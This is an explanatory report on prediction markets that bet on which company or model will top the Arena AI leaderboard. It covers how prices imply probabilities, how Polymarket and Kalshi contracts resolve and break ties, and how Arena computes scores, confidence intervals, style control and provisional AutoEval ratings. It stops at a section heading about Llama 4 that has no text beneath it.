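# Prediction markets on which company has the best AI model

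## What the markets are and how to read a price

Prediction markets on the best AI model let people bet on which company, or which model, will top a public ranking on a given date. The two largest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, open a new market every month and a longer one for the end of each year. Both determine the winner from the ranking on Arena, a website (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model and ranks the models by score.

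At the start of December 2026, Google is in front. It won the October market and almost certainly won November's. On 24 November, traders on Polymarket put Google's chance of winning the November market at 97.25% and Anthropic's at 1.45%, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). On 30 November, hours before the markets checked the leaderboard, IT之家 published Arena's ranking for the week to 29 November in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon took the first three places, and Anthropic's best model came fifth, 20 points behind Carbon.

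The market for the end of 2026 had a different favorite two months earlier. On 27 September, *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) listed Anthropic at 76 cents and OpenAI at 9 cents in Polymarket's year-end market, which pays out on the position at noon Eastern time on 31 December. A contract on Google to win October cost 8 cents the same day. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) recounts that four days later Google released Argon and took first place from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The September year-end prices are therefore a poor guide to December, and they show how fast a confident-looking price can become outdated.

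### From a price to a probability

People on these sites trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Resolution is the decision, under the contract's written rules, on which outcome gets the dollar. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which someone who buys at 40 cents collects $1 if right, for a gain of 60 cents, and loses the 40 cents if wrong. A holder can also sell the contract before it resolves, at the market price at that time.

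Suppose a trader thinks the event has probability p and the contract costs c dollars. The buyer gains 1 − c with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so the expected profit is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p − c. A trader who gives Google an 80% chance should buy at 70 cents, for an expected profit of 10 cents a contract, but has no reason to buy once the price reaches 80 cents. A trader who gives Google a 60% chance should bet against it at 70 cents. The price moves until buying and selling balance, and people read the result as the crowd's estimate, so a price of 70 cents gives an implied probability of 70%.

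Prices on Polymarket come from traders' offers, not from a bookmaker. Polymarket's *How are prices calculated* gives an example of how a market gets its first price: one person offers 60 cents for a Yes share, another offers 40 cents for a No share, and the site turns the combined dollar into one share of each. After that, the displayed price is the midpoint between the highest price any buyer is offering (the bid) and the lowest any seller will accept (the ask). With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, Polymarket displays 37%, but traders can't count on that price because a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller receives 34. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. The September listing for Anthropic has a smaller mismatch, with a price of 76 cents to buy and a displayed chance of 75%.

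An implied probability also deserves less trust when few people have traded on it. In June 2026, the year-end company market had 89 traders and about $10,000 of volume, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. One modest order could shift the price in a market that small. Fees and uneven information can also move a price away from the true probability, according to Prediction Hunt, a site that compares prices across platforms.

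### Why the prices may not add to 100%

If exactly one company can win, the companies' chances must add to 100%. Prices tend to come close, because a large gap is free money: anyone who could buy Yes on every possible winner for 97 cents in total would collect $1 whoever won. Close is usually as good as it gets, though. On 12 January 2026 Polymarket's market for the end of March had Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. With the smaller names, the outcomes in *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* came to a little over 102%. The usual rough correction is to divide each price by the total, which brings Google down to about 77%. (Anthropic won.)

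The displayed midpoints can add up to more than 100% like this because traders buy at the ask and sell at the bid, so an apparent surplus of two points may offer no profit. For example, in a different Polymarket market, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, one outcome stood at 66%, but a Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3. Buying both would cost 105.6 cents for a pair certain to pay $1.

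Long shots push totals up as well. Kalshi contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, so even a company with almost no chance may add a full percentage point. Untraded outcomes distort the total more, sometimes enough to make it meaningless. In late July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed Google at 12 cents, OpenAI at 9, and a placeholder called "Company B" at 50 cents with no trades.

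Prices that add up to less than 100% can be correct. In late August 2025, Kalshi's prices for Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Llama in the year-end market were 58, 19, 17, 2 and 2, or 98% in all, and some other model could still have won. The gap can be much larger when each contract names one specific model. According to DeFi Rate's table of results, every contract listed in Kalshi's monthly market lost in July, September and October 2026, because the model that finished first was not listed. Dividing each price by the total would have made the estimates less accurate in those months, because it adds the unlisted model's share of the probability to the listed models.

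The monthly markets use end-date contracts, which pay if the company or model is first at one stated moment. A by-date contract pays if it is first at any time before a stated date. Several companies can win in a by-date market, so the prices need not add up to 100%, and two companies could each be at 90%. For example, the broker Robinhood's 2025 market *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* paid on any company that held sole first place at a daily check before 1 January 2026.

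### Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold

Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency. In August 2025 PYMNTS described it as offshore and closed to Americans, but by November 2026 its main site was directing traders in the United States to a separate American site. Traders in its monthly AI market bet on companies, so a contract on Google pays out if any eligible Google model finishes first. In November, holders of that contract could be indifferent to whether the winner was Carbon, Argon or Neon.

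Kalshi is an American exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees futures and similar contracts. Traders in its monthly AI market bet on named models. Someone who buys Carbon wins only if that model finishes first, and loses if Argon beats it, even though both belong to Google. DeFi Rate warns against adding up the prices of the listed Claude models to get Anthropic's chance of winning, since Anthropic could win with a Claude model that Kalshi never listed.

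Manifold is a smaller site where, as The Information notes, traders use play money. Its 2025 version of the question, *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025), provided for joint winners if companies tied, and its creator announced that they planned to bet in it too. Manifold traders have a different incentive because they can't lose real money by being wrong, so a Manifold percentage is best kept apart from the other two.

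### How the markets grew

Kalshi began offering contracts on AI models in 2023. Its contract on the best AI at the end of 2025, which opened in November 2024 with ChatGPT as the clear favourite, drew wider attention (Kubinec, 2025, *Prediction markets*). A week into January 2025, Polymarket's equivalent was already split, with Google at 36% and OpenAI at 33%. In March, around the release of Grok-3, xAI's Grok rose to 35% on Kalshi and stayed above both ChatGPT and Gemini for two weeks. Gemini then took the lead, and its price passed 91% shortly after Google released Gemini 3 late in the year.

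By the summer of 2025, shorter markets were running alongside the annual ones, including a weekly "Best AI" contract on Robinhood. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) puts trading across all AI markets at around $20 million for August. PYMNTS, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Kalshi's AI volume had grown tenfold since January.

That growth did not last. According to DeFi Rate, monthly volume in Polymarket's company market rose from $7.5 million in August 2025 to a peak of $36.3 million in December. It was still $22.3 million in June 2026, but by October it had fallen to $4.2 million, nearly 90% below the peak. Kalshi's monthly model market has always been much smaller, with about $97,000 in October 2026, though the two platforms count volume differently.

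Trading across all prediction markets grew from about $100 million a month at the start of 2024 to $13 billion a month by the end of 2025, according to the newsletter that carried Kubinec's account. Most of that trading is unrelated to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Even in their best month, the markets on the top AI model made up roughly 0.3% of the industry's trading.

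### Three things that can reverse

News that the AI race has "flipped" can refer to any of three events, and they happen at very different rates.

The most common is a price reversal, a change in which company traders favour. The prospect of a new model can cause one even if the ranking stays the same. The favourite in the year-end 2025 contract changed from ChatGPT to Grok to Gemini long before the contract paid out. The favourite for the end of 2026 has also changed. Octagon AI reported Gemini leading Kalshi's market at 48% early in the year, and by late September Anthropic was the favourite on Polymarket at 75%. Google's October contract moved faster than either. It was at 8 cents on 27 September, and by 13 October *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported Google at 70% and Anthropic at 23%.

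The top model can also change while the company stays the same. In the autumn of 2026, Google's Carbon replaced Google's Argon at the top of Arena's list. The change didn't affect traders holding a Google contract on Polymarket, but traders holding Argon on Kalshi went from winning to losing.

A lead change happens when a different company is first than on the previous check date. Google's Argon caused one when it overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so Google won October after Anthropic had won September. Lead changes are rare, with only two in the fifteen monthly results from August 2025 to October 2026, though the favourites and top models changed more often. Someone who followed only prices could easily believe that a different company takes the lead in AI every few weeks.

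### Why people treat them as a guide to the AI race

Prediction markets appeal partly because they reduce a constant stream of model releases, each with its own benchmark scores, to one number that moves within the day. There is also a serious argument that this number should be accurate, because bettors have a reason to look for information and to correct a price they think is wrong. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) cites both theory and experience for the view that more bettors make a market more accurate. The Information makes a milder case, that AI bets may hold clues to what people who follow the field closely expect. A Kalshi spokesman went much further, telling PYMNTS that its markets are "extremely efficient" and a "source of truth" on AI progress. Kalshi sells the contracts, so it has a commercial interest in making that claim.

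Kubinec finds the prices useful as a measure of sentiment but is wary of trusting them beyond that. The platforms advertise heavily to ordinary traders with no inside knowledge. In December 2025, Polymarket's prices implied a 29% chance that another company would buy OpenAI within about a year, and a 36% chance for Anthropic. Given what both companies were worth, Kubinec took those figures as a sign that the traders might not be very rational. This is some reason for caution, but mispricing in the takeover markets doesn't prove that the leaderboard markets are mispriced too.

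A bigger problem is that people read too much into the price. 吳 took Google's 70% in October as a judgement on technology companies' strength in AI development, and expected the lead to give Google a more pivotal role in AI worldwide. The contract depended only on which company would be first on one ranking at noon on 31 October. In the last week of November, Google held the top three places for text, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on Arena's separate rankings for front-end web development and AI agents.

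## How the contracts decide a winner

Arena's votes can produce more than one winner on the same day. The site gives every model both a rank and a score, visitors can switch one of its statistical adjustments on or off, and the table can change within hours. Polymarket and Kalshi therefore have to specify which page, setting and column they use, the minute they check it, and what happens in a tie. They use the same page and setting, but they differ enough on the column, the time and the tie rule that the same leaderboard can produce a different winner on each platform.

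### The page and the setting

Both platforms use Arena's overall text leaderboard, though Kalshi's documents still use the leaderboard's old name. *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for its monthly market on named models, lists the source as the "LMSYS Chatbot Arena LLM leaderboard". LMSYS is the research group that started the site. The web address in the terms isn't binding, so a new address doesn't affect the contract. If Arena renames a model, the contract still covers the model under its new name.

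Both platforms also turn off style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Arena leaves it on by default, so someone who opens the site may see a different ranking from the one that decides the contracts. Kalshi tells traders to check the "Remove Style Control" toggle, and Polymarket's newer rules link to the unadjusted table. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces a 2025 Polymarket contract with the same check time but style control on.

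### Kalshi's end-date and by-date contracts

Under TOPMODEL, a contract pays if the named model is top by Rank (UB) at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date. Rank (UB) counts only the rivals whose scores are clearly higher after allowing for statistical uncertainty, so several models can share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by higher Arena score, then by more votes, then by earlier release. If Arena corrects the table after 10:00, the payout stays the same.

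Kalshi's by-date terms, *TOPAI*, cover organisations. A contract pays if its organisation has the top-ranked model on any day after the contract opens and before a stated date. Kalshi checks the ranking once a day, at 10:00 a.m., so a lead gained at 11:00 a.m. and lost overnight doesn't count. If the organisation is first at a check, the contract expires early and pays then.

TOPAI is stricter about ties and doesn't count days when the organisation's model shares first place with another. The 2025 version on Robinhood, which resells Kalshi's contracts, had the same rule. A model that ties for first place but has the higher score can therefore win under TOPMODEL, while its developer gets no credit under TOPAI from the same table.

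Polymarket treats ties the opposite way in its own by-date market for 2026. A company needs to reach the highest rank by 11:59 p.m. on 31 December, and a tie for first is enough.

Kalshi also sells contracts on whether a company will have the top-ranked language model on a given date, which are the closest match to Polymarket's monthly market. The federal regulator's register, *Designated Contract Market Products* (CFTC, 2024), gives 13 March 2024 as the certification date for one of these contracts. More recent examples include a weekly market in Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) and the year-end market in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. Both use the same tie-breaks as TOPMODEL.

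Earlier company contracts had no tie-breaks. Mantic's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, a copy of a Manifold market, quotes a clarification that Kalshi issued on 14 March 2024, when two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 shared first place with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Kalshi explained that the rank column, not the score, decided the market. If two GPT-4 models tied, the OpenAI contract would still pay out, but if GPT-4 and Claude tied, both companies' contracts would lose. The creator of the Manifold market preferred to pay out 50% on each tied company.

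Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* kept the old approach, so a tie under Rank (UB) made every contract in the market lose. Read literally, this rule applied even to a tie between two Google models, which Kalshi's 2024 clarification would have treated as a Google win. Robinhood added that an amendment effective in April 2025 didn't apply to this market, which suggests that the amendment introduced the newer tie-breaks. So for the rest of that year, a tie-break could settle a statistical tie in one Kalshi market, while the same tie made every contract lose in another.

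### How Polymarket changed its wording

Polymarket has always checked the table for its company contract at noon Eastern time, two hours after Kalshi. In August 2025, the company whose model had the highest Arena score won, regardless of the model's rank, according to the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. If two companies had equal scores, the one first in alphabetical order won.

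Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, which resolved on 31 January 2026, still used the same wording. By the spring, Polymarket had switched to rank. A contract on the best named model on 8 May, recorded by the market tracker Struct, ordered models by Arena's "Rank" column. The year-end 2026 company contract on Polymarket Explorer also uses rank, and breaks ties by unrounded score, then by alphabetical order of company names. In an exact tie, Anthropic would beat Google, and Google would beat xAI.

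The switch changes the winner only when two scores look equal on the page but differ in their decimals. No rival can have a clearly higher score than the top-scoring model, so that model always holds rank 1, alone or with others. Breaking the tie by score then picks the same model as the 2025 rule. The old rule didn't say to check the unrounded scores, so alphabetical order could settle an apparent tie that is now settled by the decimals.

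Some later contracts exclude models with provisional scores. Arena sometimes publishes these scores, marked AutoEval, which come from a model trained to predict human votes. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* (2026), which opened on 14 August, excludes any model marked AutoEval at the check time, regardless of its displayed rank or score. DeFi Rate gives the same exclusion for the company market for December 2026.

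The year-end contract uses the same table as the December contract and also resolves at noon on 31 December, but its June 2026 rules don't mention AutoEval. If a new model were first on a provisional score then, it wouldn't count in the December contract, but it would win the year-end contract under a literal reading of those rules. Polymarket could remove the mismatch with a clarification.

Polymarket has switched from model rankings to company rankings for at least one market. *Second-best AI Lab end of October?* used the "Lab Rank" column, in which Arena ranks companies, with the models table as a fallback if the lab ranking was ambiguous or unavailable. A company ranking makes second place clearer, because one company may hold the top three positions in the models table.

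### If the leaderboard is unavailable

If Arena is down at noon, Polymarket keeps the market open and uses the first check after the site returns. A company that was behind on the 31st could win by taking the lead during a long outage. If the leaderboard disappears for good, Polymarket would use another source for the 2025 contracts and the year-end 2026 contract, but the newer monthly contracts would pay "Other". Anyone holding Google or Anthropic in those monthly markets would lose, even if that company had been far ahead the day before.

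Kalshi has more discretion. When Kalshi can't determine the result, TOPMODEL refers to Rule 6.3(b) of the exchange's rulebook. The 2025 edition lets Kalshi pay out at the last traded price, so a contract last sold at 10 cents pays 10 cents to the Yes side and 90 cents to the No side. If there is no such price, or Kalshi thinks it unfair, a committee sets the payout, and traders can't appeal. Kalshi may also postpone the expiry or name a new source when the old one becomes unavailable or changes significantly.

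A short outage could therefore lead the two platforms to pay out differently. Suppose Google's contract trades at 97 cents when the leaderboard site fails, and a rival takes first place before the site comes back. Polymarket would wait for the site to return and pay holders of the rival's contract. Kalshi could do the same, or it could pay holders of Google's contract 97 cents per contract.

Even while the site is working, Kalshi may start a review before settlement if something casts doubt on the source's reliability or transparency. The committee then has 24 hours to decide the outcome.

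### Months when every Kalshi contract lost

In July, September and October 2026, Kalshi had not listed the winning model, so all its monthly contracts lost. Polymarket still paid out on Anthropic in July and September, and on Google in October.

Under TOPMODEL, Kalshi chooses which models to list, and each contract covers one entry on the leaderboard. A month is long enough for a developer to release something new, as Google did at the start of October, when Kalshi's market covered only three models. One release can produce several entries because Arena ranks a model's settings separately. In August, traders could choose between claude-opus-5-high and claude-opus-5-max, which are the same model with different amounts of computing effort per answer.

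Polymarket's named-model markets have a similar gap because Polymarket adds no models after a market opens, but they include an "Other" outcome that pays if an unlisted model wins. Kalshi's monthly market has no equivalent, so in July everyone who bought Yes on a listed model lost, and everyone who bought No collected $1 a contract. July was Kalshi's second-busiest month of the fifteen, with $1.69 million in volume, according to DeFi Rate's figures.

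The missing outcome also affects what the prices should add up to. Imagine three listed models whose Yes prices total 90 cents. Ignoring fees and spreads, a trader can buy No on all three for $2.10. If a listed model wins, two of the No contracts pay, and the trader gets $2 and loses 10 cents. If an unlisted model wins, all three pay, and the trader makes 90 cents. The trade breaks even on average when the chance of an unlisted winner is 10%, so a total of 90 cents implies a 10% chance that Kalshi has left out the winner. A trader who expects a surprise release would consider even 90 cents too high.

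### One leaderboard, several results

The invented leaderboard below illustrates the differences. Suppose that it appears on 31 December and doesn't change between 10:00 a.m. and noon, and that Polymarket's "Rank" is the same column as Kalshi's "Rank (UB)".

| Model | Company | Rank | Score shown | Score with decimals | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar-Preview | Cedar | 1 | 1,510 | 1,510.0 | AutoEval |
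| Birch-Max | Birch | 1 | 1,503 | 1,503.4 | 6,000 |
| Alder-Pro | Alder | 1 | 1,503 | 1,502.8 | 15,000 |
| Birch-Base | Birch | 4 | 1,480 | 1,480.1 | 22,000 |

The named-model markets on both platforms list only Alder-Pro and Birch-Base because they opened before Birch released Birch-Max in mid-December. The company markets have contracts for all three companies.

Without Cedar-Preview in the table, Birch-Max and Alder-Pro would share first place. Under its current rules, Polymarket would compare their scores including decimals and pay out on Birch, because Birch-Max leads by 0.6 points. Under the 2025 wording, the scores shown on the page would be equal, so Alder would win by alphabetical order.

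Kalshi's terms refer to the highest Arena score without mentioning decimals. If Kalshi uses the scores shown on the page, the models are still tied on score, and Alder-Pro wins because it has more votes. Kalshi would then pay holders of the Alder-Pro contract, while Polymarket would pay holders of the Birch contract. If Kalshi uses the decimals, Birch-Max wins, and both listed contracts lose because neither is on Birch-Max.

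The by-date contracts differ even more. Alder and Birch are tied for first, so TOPAI, which requires a sole leader, pays nothing that day. Polymarket's by-date market accepts ties and pays out on both companies.

If Cedar-Preview is put back, Birch still wins on Polymarket, whose current monthly rules exclude Cedar-Preview. TOPMODEL has no exclusion for AutoEval, so on a literal reading Cedar-Preview wins on score, and Alder-Pro's holders lose to a model that no one has voted on. Kalshi might well send such a case to its review committee, so the Kalshi entries in the last column show what the text implies, not a certain outcome.

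| Contract | Pays without Cedar-Preview | Pays with Cedar-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket company, 2025 wording | Alder | Cedar |
| Polymarket company, December 2026 wording | Birch | Birch |
| Polymarket company, year-end 2026 wording | Birch | Cedar |
| Polymarket named model | Other | Other |
| Kalshi named model (TOPMODEL) | Alder-Pro | No listed model |
| Kalshi company, year-end 2025 wording | No company | No company |
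| Kalshi company, 2026 wording | Alder | Cedar |
| Kalshi by-date (TOPAI) | No company that day | No company that day |
| Polymarket by-date, 2026 | Alder and Birch | Alder and Birch at least |

The Kalshi rows for TOPMODEL and the 2026 company contract assume that Kalshi uses the scores on the page. The two-hour gap could change the results again. If new votes at 11:00 a.m. raised Alder-Pro's score to 1,504, Polymarket's December contract would pay out on Alder instead of Birch, while Kalshi's results would stay the same.

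Such close finishes may be rare. But the example needs nothing exotic, only a statistical tie, a recent release and a provisional score.

### Which prices can be compared

A company's price can be much higher than the price of any one of its models when traders are nearly certain which company will win but split over which model will. In early August 2026, Claude traded at 98 cents on Robinhood to be first on 10 August. In Polymarket's named-model market for the end of that month, the favourite was one setting of a Claude release, at 53%. Another setting of the same release had 45%, and an older Claude model had most of the rest.

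In a market on individual models, the favourite can also lose even though its company wins. Solflare's *What will be the top AI model this month?* (2026) showed claude-opus-4-6-thinking at 73% for the end of February and plain claude-opus-4-6 at 10%. The plain version won, so bets on the favourite lost, although a bet on Anthropic would have paid. The two prices implied an 83% chance for Anthropic, or more if unlisted Claude models could win.

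By-date prices are easier to misread because they look like forecasts of the final result. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* (2026) priced OpenAI at 57%. On the same day, Solflare's listing for 31 December priced OpenAI's ChatGPT at 15%. Both prices can be right if OpenAI was likely to lead at some point but unlikely to stay there. Apart from wins that depend on a tie-break, a company that is first on 31 December has also been first at some point that year. Dividing 15 by 57 therefore gives an implied chance of about 26% that OpenAI would be first at the end of the year if it took the lead at all.

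The fairest comparison across the platforms is between their year-end company contracts. Solflare's listing of Kalshi's contract showed Claude at 51%, Gemini at 26% and ChatGPT at 15%. A copy of Polymarket's page showed Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15% and OpenAI at 11%. The two listings may come from different days, so news in between could explain part of the 16-point difference for Anthropic.

If the prices had been available at the same time, a trader could have bought Claude on Kalshi for 51 cents and bet against Anthropic on Polymarket for 33. The pair costs 84 cents and pays $1 whenever both markets have the same result for Anthropic. It pays nothing if Anthropic is second at 10:00 a.m. and first at noon, or if a tie-break goes against it on Kalshi and for it on Polymarket. Before fees, the trader would expect a profit unless the chance of losing both bets exceeded the chance of winning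 both by at least 16 percentage points. The two hours between the checks and the different tie-break rules are very unlikely to add that much risk. Thin trading in Polymarket's year-end market is a more likely reason for such a price difference to persist, since a trader might not have found many contracts at 33 cents.

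## How the Arena ranking is made and how firm first place is

Arena reveals the names of the two models only after the user has picked the better answer or declared a tie. Votes that users cast after seeing the names don't count, according to Contrary Research. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.24 million votes on 427 models for its text ranking.

### From votes to scores

Ranking the models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests that gives every competitor a single number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths β_A and β_B, then

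P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

The predicted chance that one model beats another depends only on their difference in strength, so Arena can compare models that have rarely been paired. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 60%. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Arena's statistical model multiplies these odds, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the calculation as a logistic regression. Each vote is one row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model wins and 0 if it loses. The regression finds the model strengths that make the actual votes most likely.

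Arena calculates its scores by fitting all the votes together, so their order doesn't matter. People often call these Elo scores, after the chess ratings, but chess ratings change after each game and so depend on the order of the games. The advantage of Arena's method, as *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains, is that if each model has a fixed true strength, the fitted score converges on it as votes accumulate, while a running Elo score doesn't.

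Arena's scores do keep the Elo scale, on which 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds, as in the sample code in genai4a11's *Chatbot Arena*. For two models with scores S_A and S_B, this gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400))

On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. A 7-point lead means Carbon should win about 51.0% of the votes between them, excluding ties. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps. Its last column shows roughly how many direct votes between two models are needed for the 95% margin of error to be as small as the lead.

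| Gap in points | Leader's expected share of votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 29,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| 11 | 51.6% | 3,800 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points, but someone who tried both on a few dozen questions would have little chance of noticing which one the public preferred. Arena can detect small gaps because it has so many votes and also uses each model's results against all the other models.

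### Confidence intervals and ranks

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, which narrows as votes arrive. Halving the interval takes about four times as many votes. In one Arena table from November 2026, Carbon had 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and Argon had 1,522 ± 5 points from 20,779 votes.

In July 2025, Arena changed how it calculates these intervals, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It had used bootstrapping, which involves drawing many random samples from the votes, recalculating the scores for each sample and measuring how much they vary. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

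The ranks changed more visibly, on 14 November 2025. Previously, models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Arena now gives every model a unique rank by score, and next to it a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

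The best rank is in effect the old Rank (UB), the name that Kalshi's terms still use. In the November table, a Meta model was third with 1,511 ± 6, so its upper limit was 1,517. The lower limits of Google's two models, Carbon and Argon, were 1,516 and 1,517. Neither was above 1,517, so Meta's model had a best rank of 1. Three models from two companies therefore shared first place under Rank (UB), while Carbon alone was first in the plain rank column. Anthropic's leading model had an upper limit of 1,513, below the lower limits of both Google models, so its best rank was 3.

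Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious test, and it can show a tie when the evidence favours one model. Argon led Meta's model by 11 points, which is no more than the sum of their margins of error (5 and 6 points), so Rank (UB) has them level. But if the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(5² + 6²), or about 8 points. A direct comparison would therefore put Argon ahead.

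Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon is much weaker, since the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points. On the same assumptions, the chance that Carbon is really stronger than Argon is roughly three in four, while the chance that Argon is stronger than Meta's model is above 99%. Google's first place was therefore much firmer than Carbon's, and a bet on Google carried less statistical risk than a bet on Carbon.

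First place can mean very little when a model has few votes. In a smaller Arena table from early November, the top Google model had 1,544 ± 19 points from 1,022 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 13.

Scores also change after a model's debut. 杨 reports that Argon entered the list with 1,525 points. By 22 October it had 1,517 points from about 10,000 votes, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, and a month later it had 1,520. The 8-point drop was larger than Carbon's lead over Argon on 22 November.

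### Style control

Users tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers, even when the content is no better. For style control, LMSYS added terms to the regression for four features of the answers: length, headings, bold text and lists. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ·z)))

where z is the set of differences in style between the two answers and γ is the set of weights that the regression finds for them. Each model's β is then its strength with the effect of style taken out.

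LMSYS measures the difference in length between two answers as a share of their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the result so that it can compare the weights. Length had the largest weight at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

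If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains an advantage equal to about 43 Arena points, six times Carbon's lead over Argon.

In August 2024, the style adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first overall, but on the hardest prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, so style can affect the top of a ranking too.

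Style control could take away credit that a model deserves, because longer answers may also be better. For example, an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer, and more likely to be right, than one that only states a result. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials, since a regression on existing votes can't fully separate length from quality.

Style control was Arena's default by 26 August 2025. On that day Arena returned its search ranking to the unadjusted score because style seemed to have a different effect there, which implies that the other rankings already used the adjustment. Style control is also described as the default in a Polymarket contract for November 2025, included in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?*. The November 2026 scores above come from the default table, but the main monthly contracts use the unadjusted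 one, so the leads that decide them may be larger or smaller than those shown here.

### Scores before the votes arrive

Arena can calculate a provisional AutoEval score for a new model in less than an hour. The score comes from a reward model, a system trained on millions of past votes.

AutoEval takes real prompts from the site, along with another model's answers, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability, so the new model might get 0.7 of a vote and the other model 0.3. Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. Once enough people have voted on the new model, their votes determine its score.

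To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tried it on models released later. In comparisons across more than 40 models, the reward model picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when the gap was more than 15. Arena considers two models within 5 points of each other statistically indistinguishable even with human votes.

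These results are helpful for drawing up a shortlist but less helpful for choosing a winner. Arena gives no separate accuracy figure for gaps of 5 to 10 points, and Carbon's lead over Argon on 22 November was in that range. Arena also reports a correlation above 0.98 between the AutoEval and human rankings, but when scores are spread over hundreds of points, a method can get nearly all of the order right and still swap the top two. This is a fair reason for Polymarket to exclude AutoEval scores from its newer monthly contracts.

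### When the method changes

Arena can change the scores without any company releasing a model. The changelog includes several revisions that affected which votes count, or how much.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts (about 10% of votes) and for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity (under 4%) |
| 23 July 2025 | New weights for votes, to correct for some models appearing more often than others |
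| 17 September 2025 | Removal of votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns |
| 13 January 2026 | More consistent filtering of all votes, with minimal changes in rank |
| 12 May 2026 | Inclusion of votes from battles that begin in direct chats |

The May 2026 change affected the kind of questions models are given. In a direct chat, a user talks to one model instead of comparing two. Since March, Arena had been converting 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting the votes from those battles. It also planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so older models' scores could change too.

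These battles start mid-conversation and involve longer, harder prompts and more coding, so a model that is good at such work can gain points without any model changing. Arena also found that, in the new votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It added a term for each bias to the regression, as it does for style. It expected scores to "shift slightly", which can be enough to change the leader when the top two models are only a few points apart.

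The July 2025 weights address an older problem, which is that some models have many more comparisons than others. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that fitted several rating systems to part of the Arena votes and part of a second dataset, then checked them against the rest. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, worked better when the numbers were uneven.

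The number of Arena votes varies widely between models, and a new leader tends to have relatively few. In the November table, first-placed Carbon had 4,273 votes, while an Anthropic model in sixth place had 84,375. Arena now gives more weight to battles between models that appear less often. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking depends more on fewer votes, so the confidence intervals widen and more models tie.

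The scores depend partly on how Arena treats ties. When it leaves out tied votes, the top two Google models score 1,550 and 1,547. Their lead over Meta's model grows by about 2 points, but the order at the top stays the same.

Outsiders can check part of the ranking by running LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code the company released in December 2025, on the published sets of votes. The filters that decide which votes count are separate from that code, so an independent check still relies on Arena's own selection of votes.

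### Llama 4 and private testing

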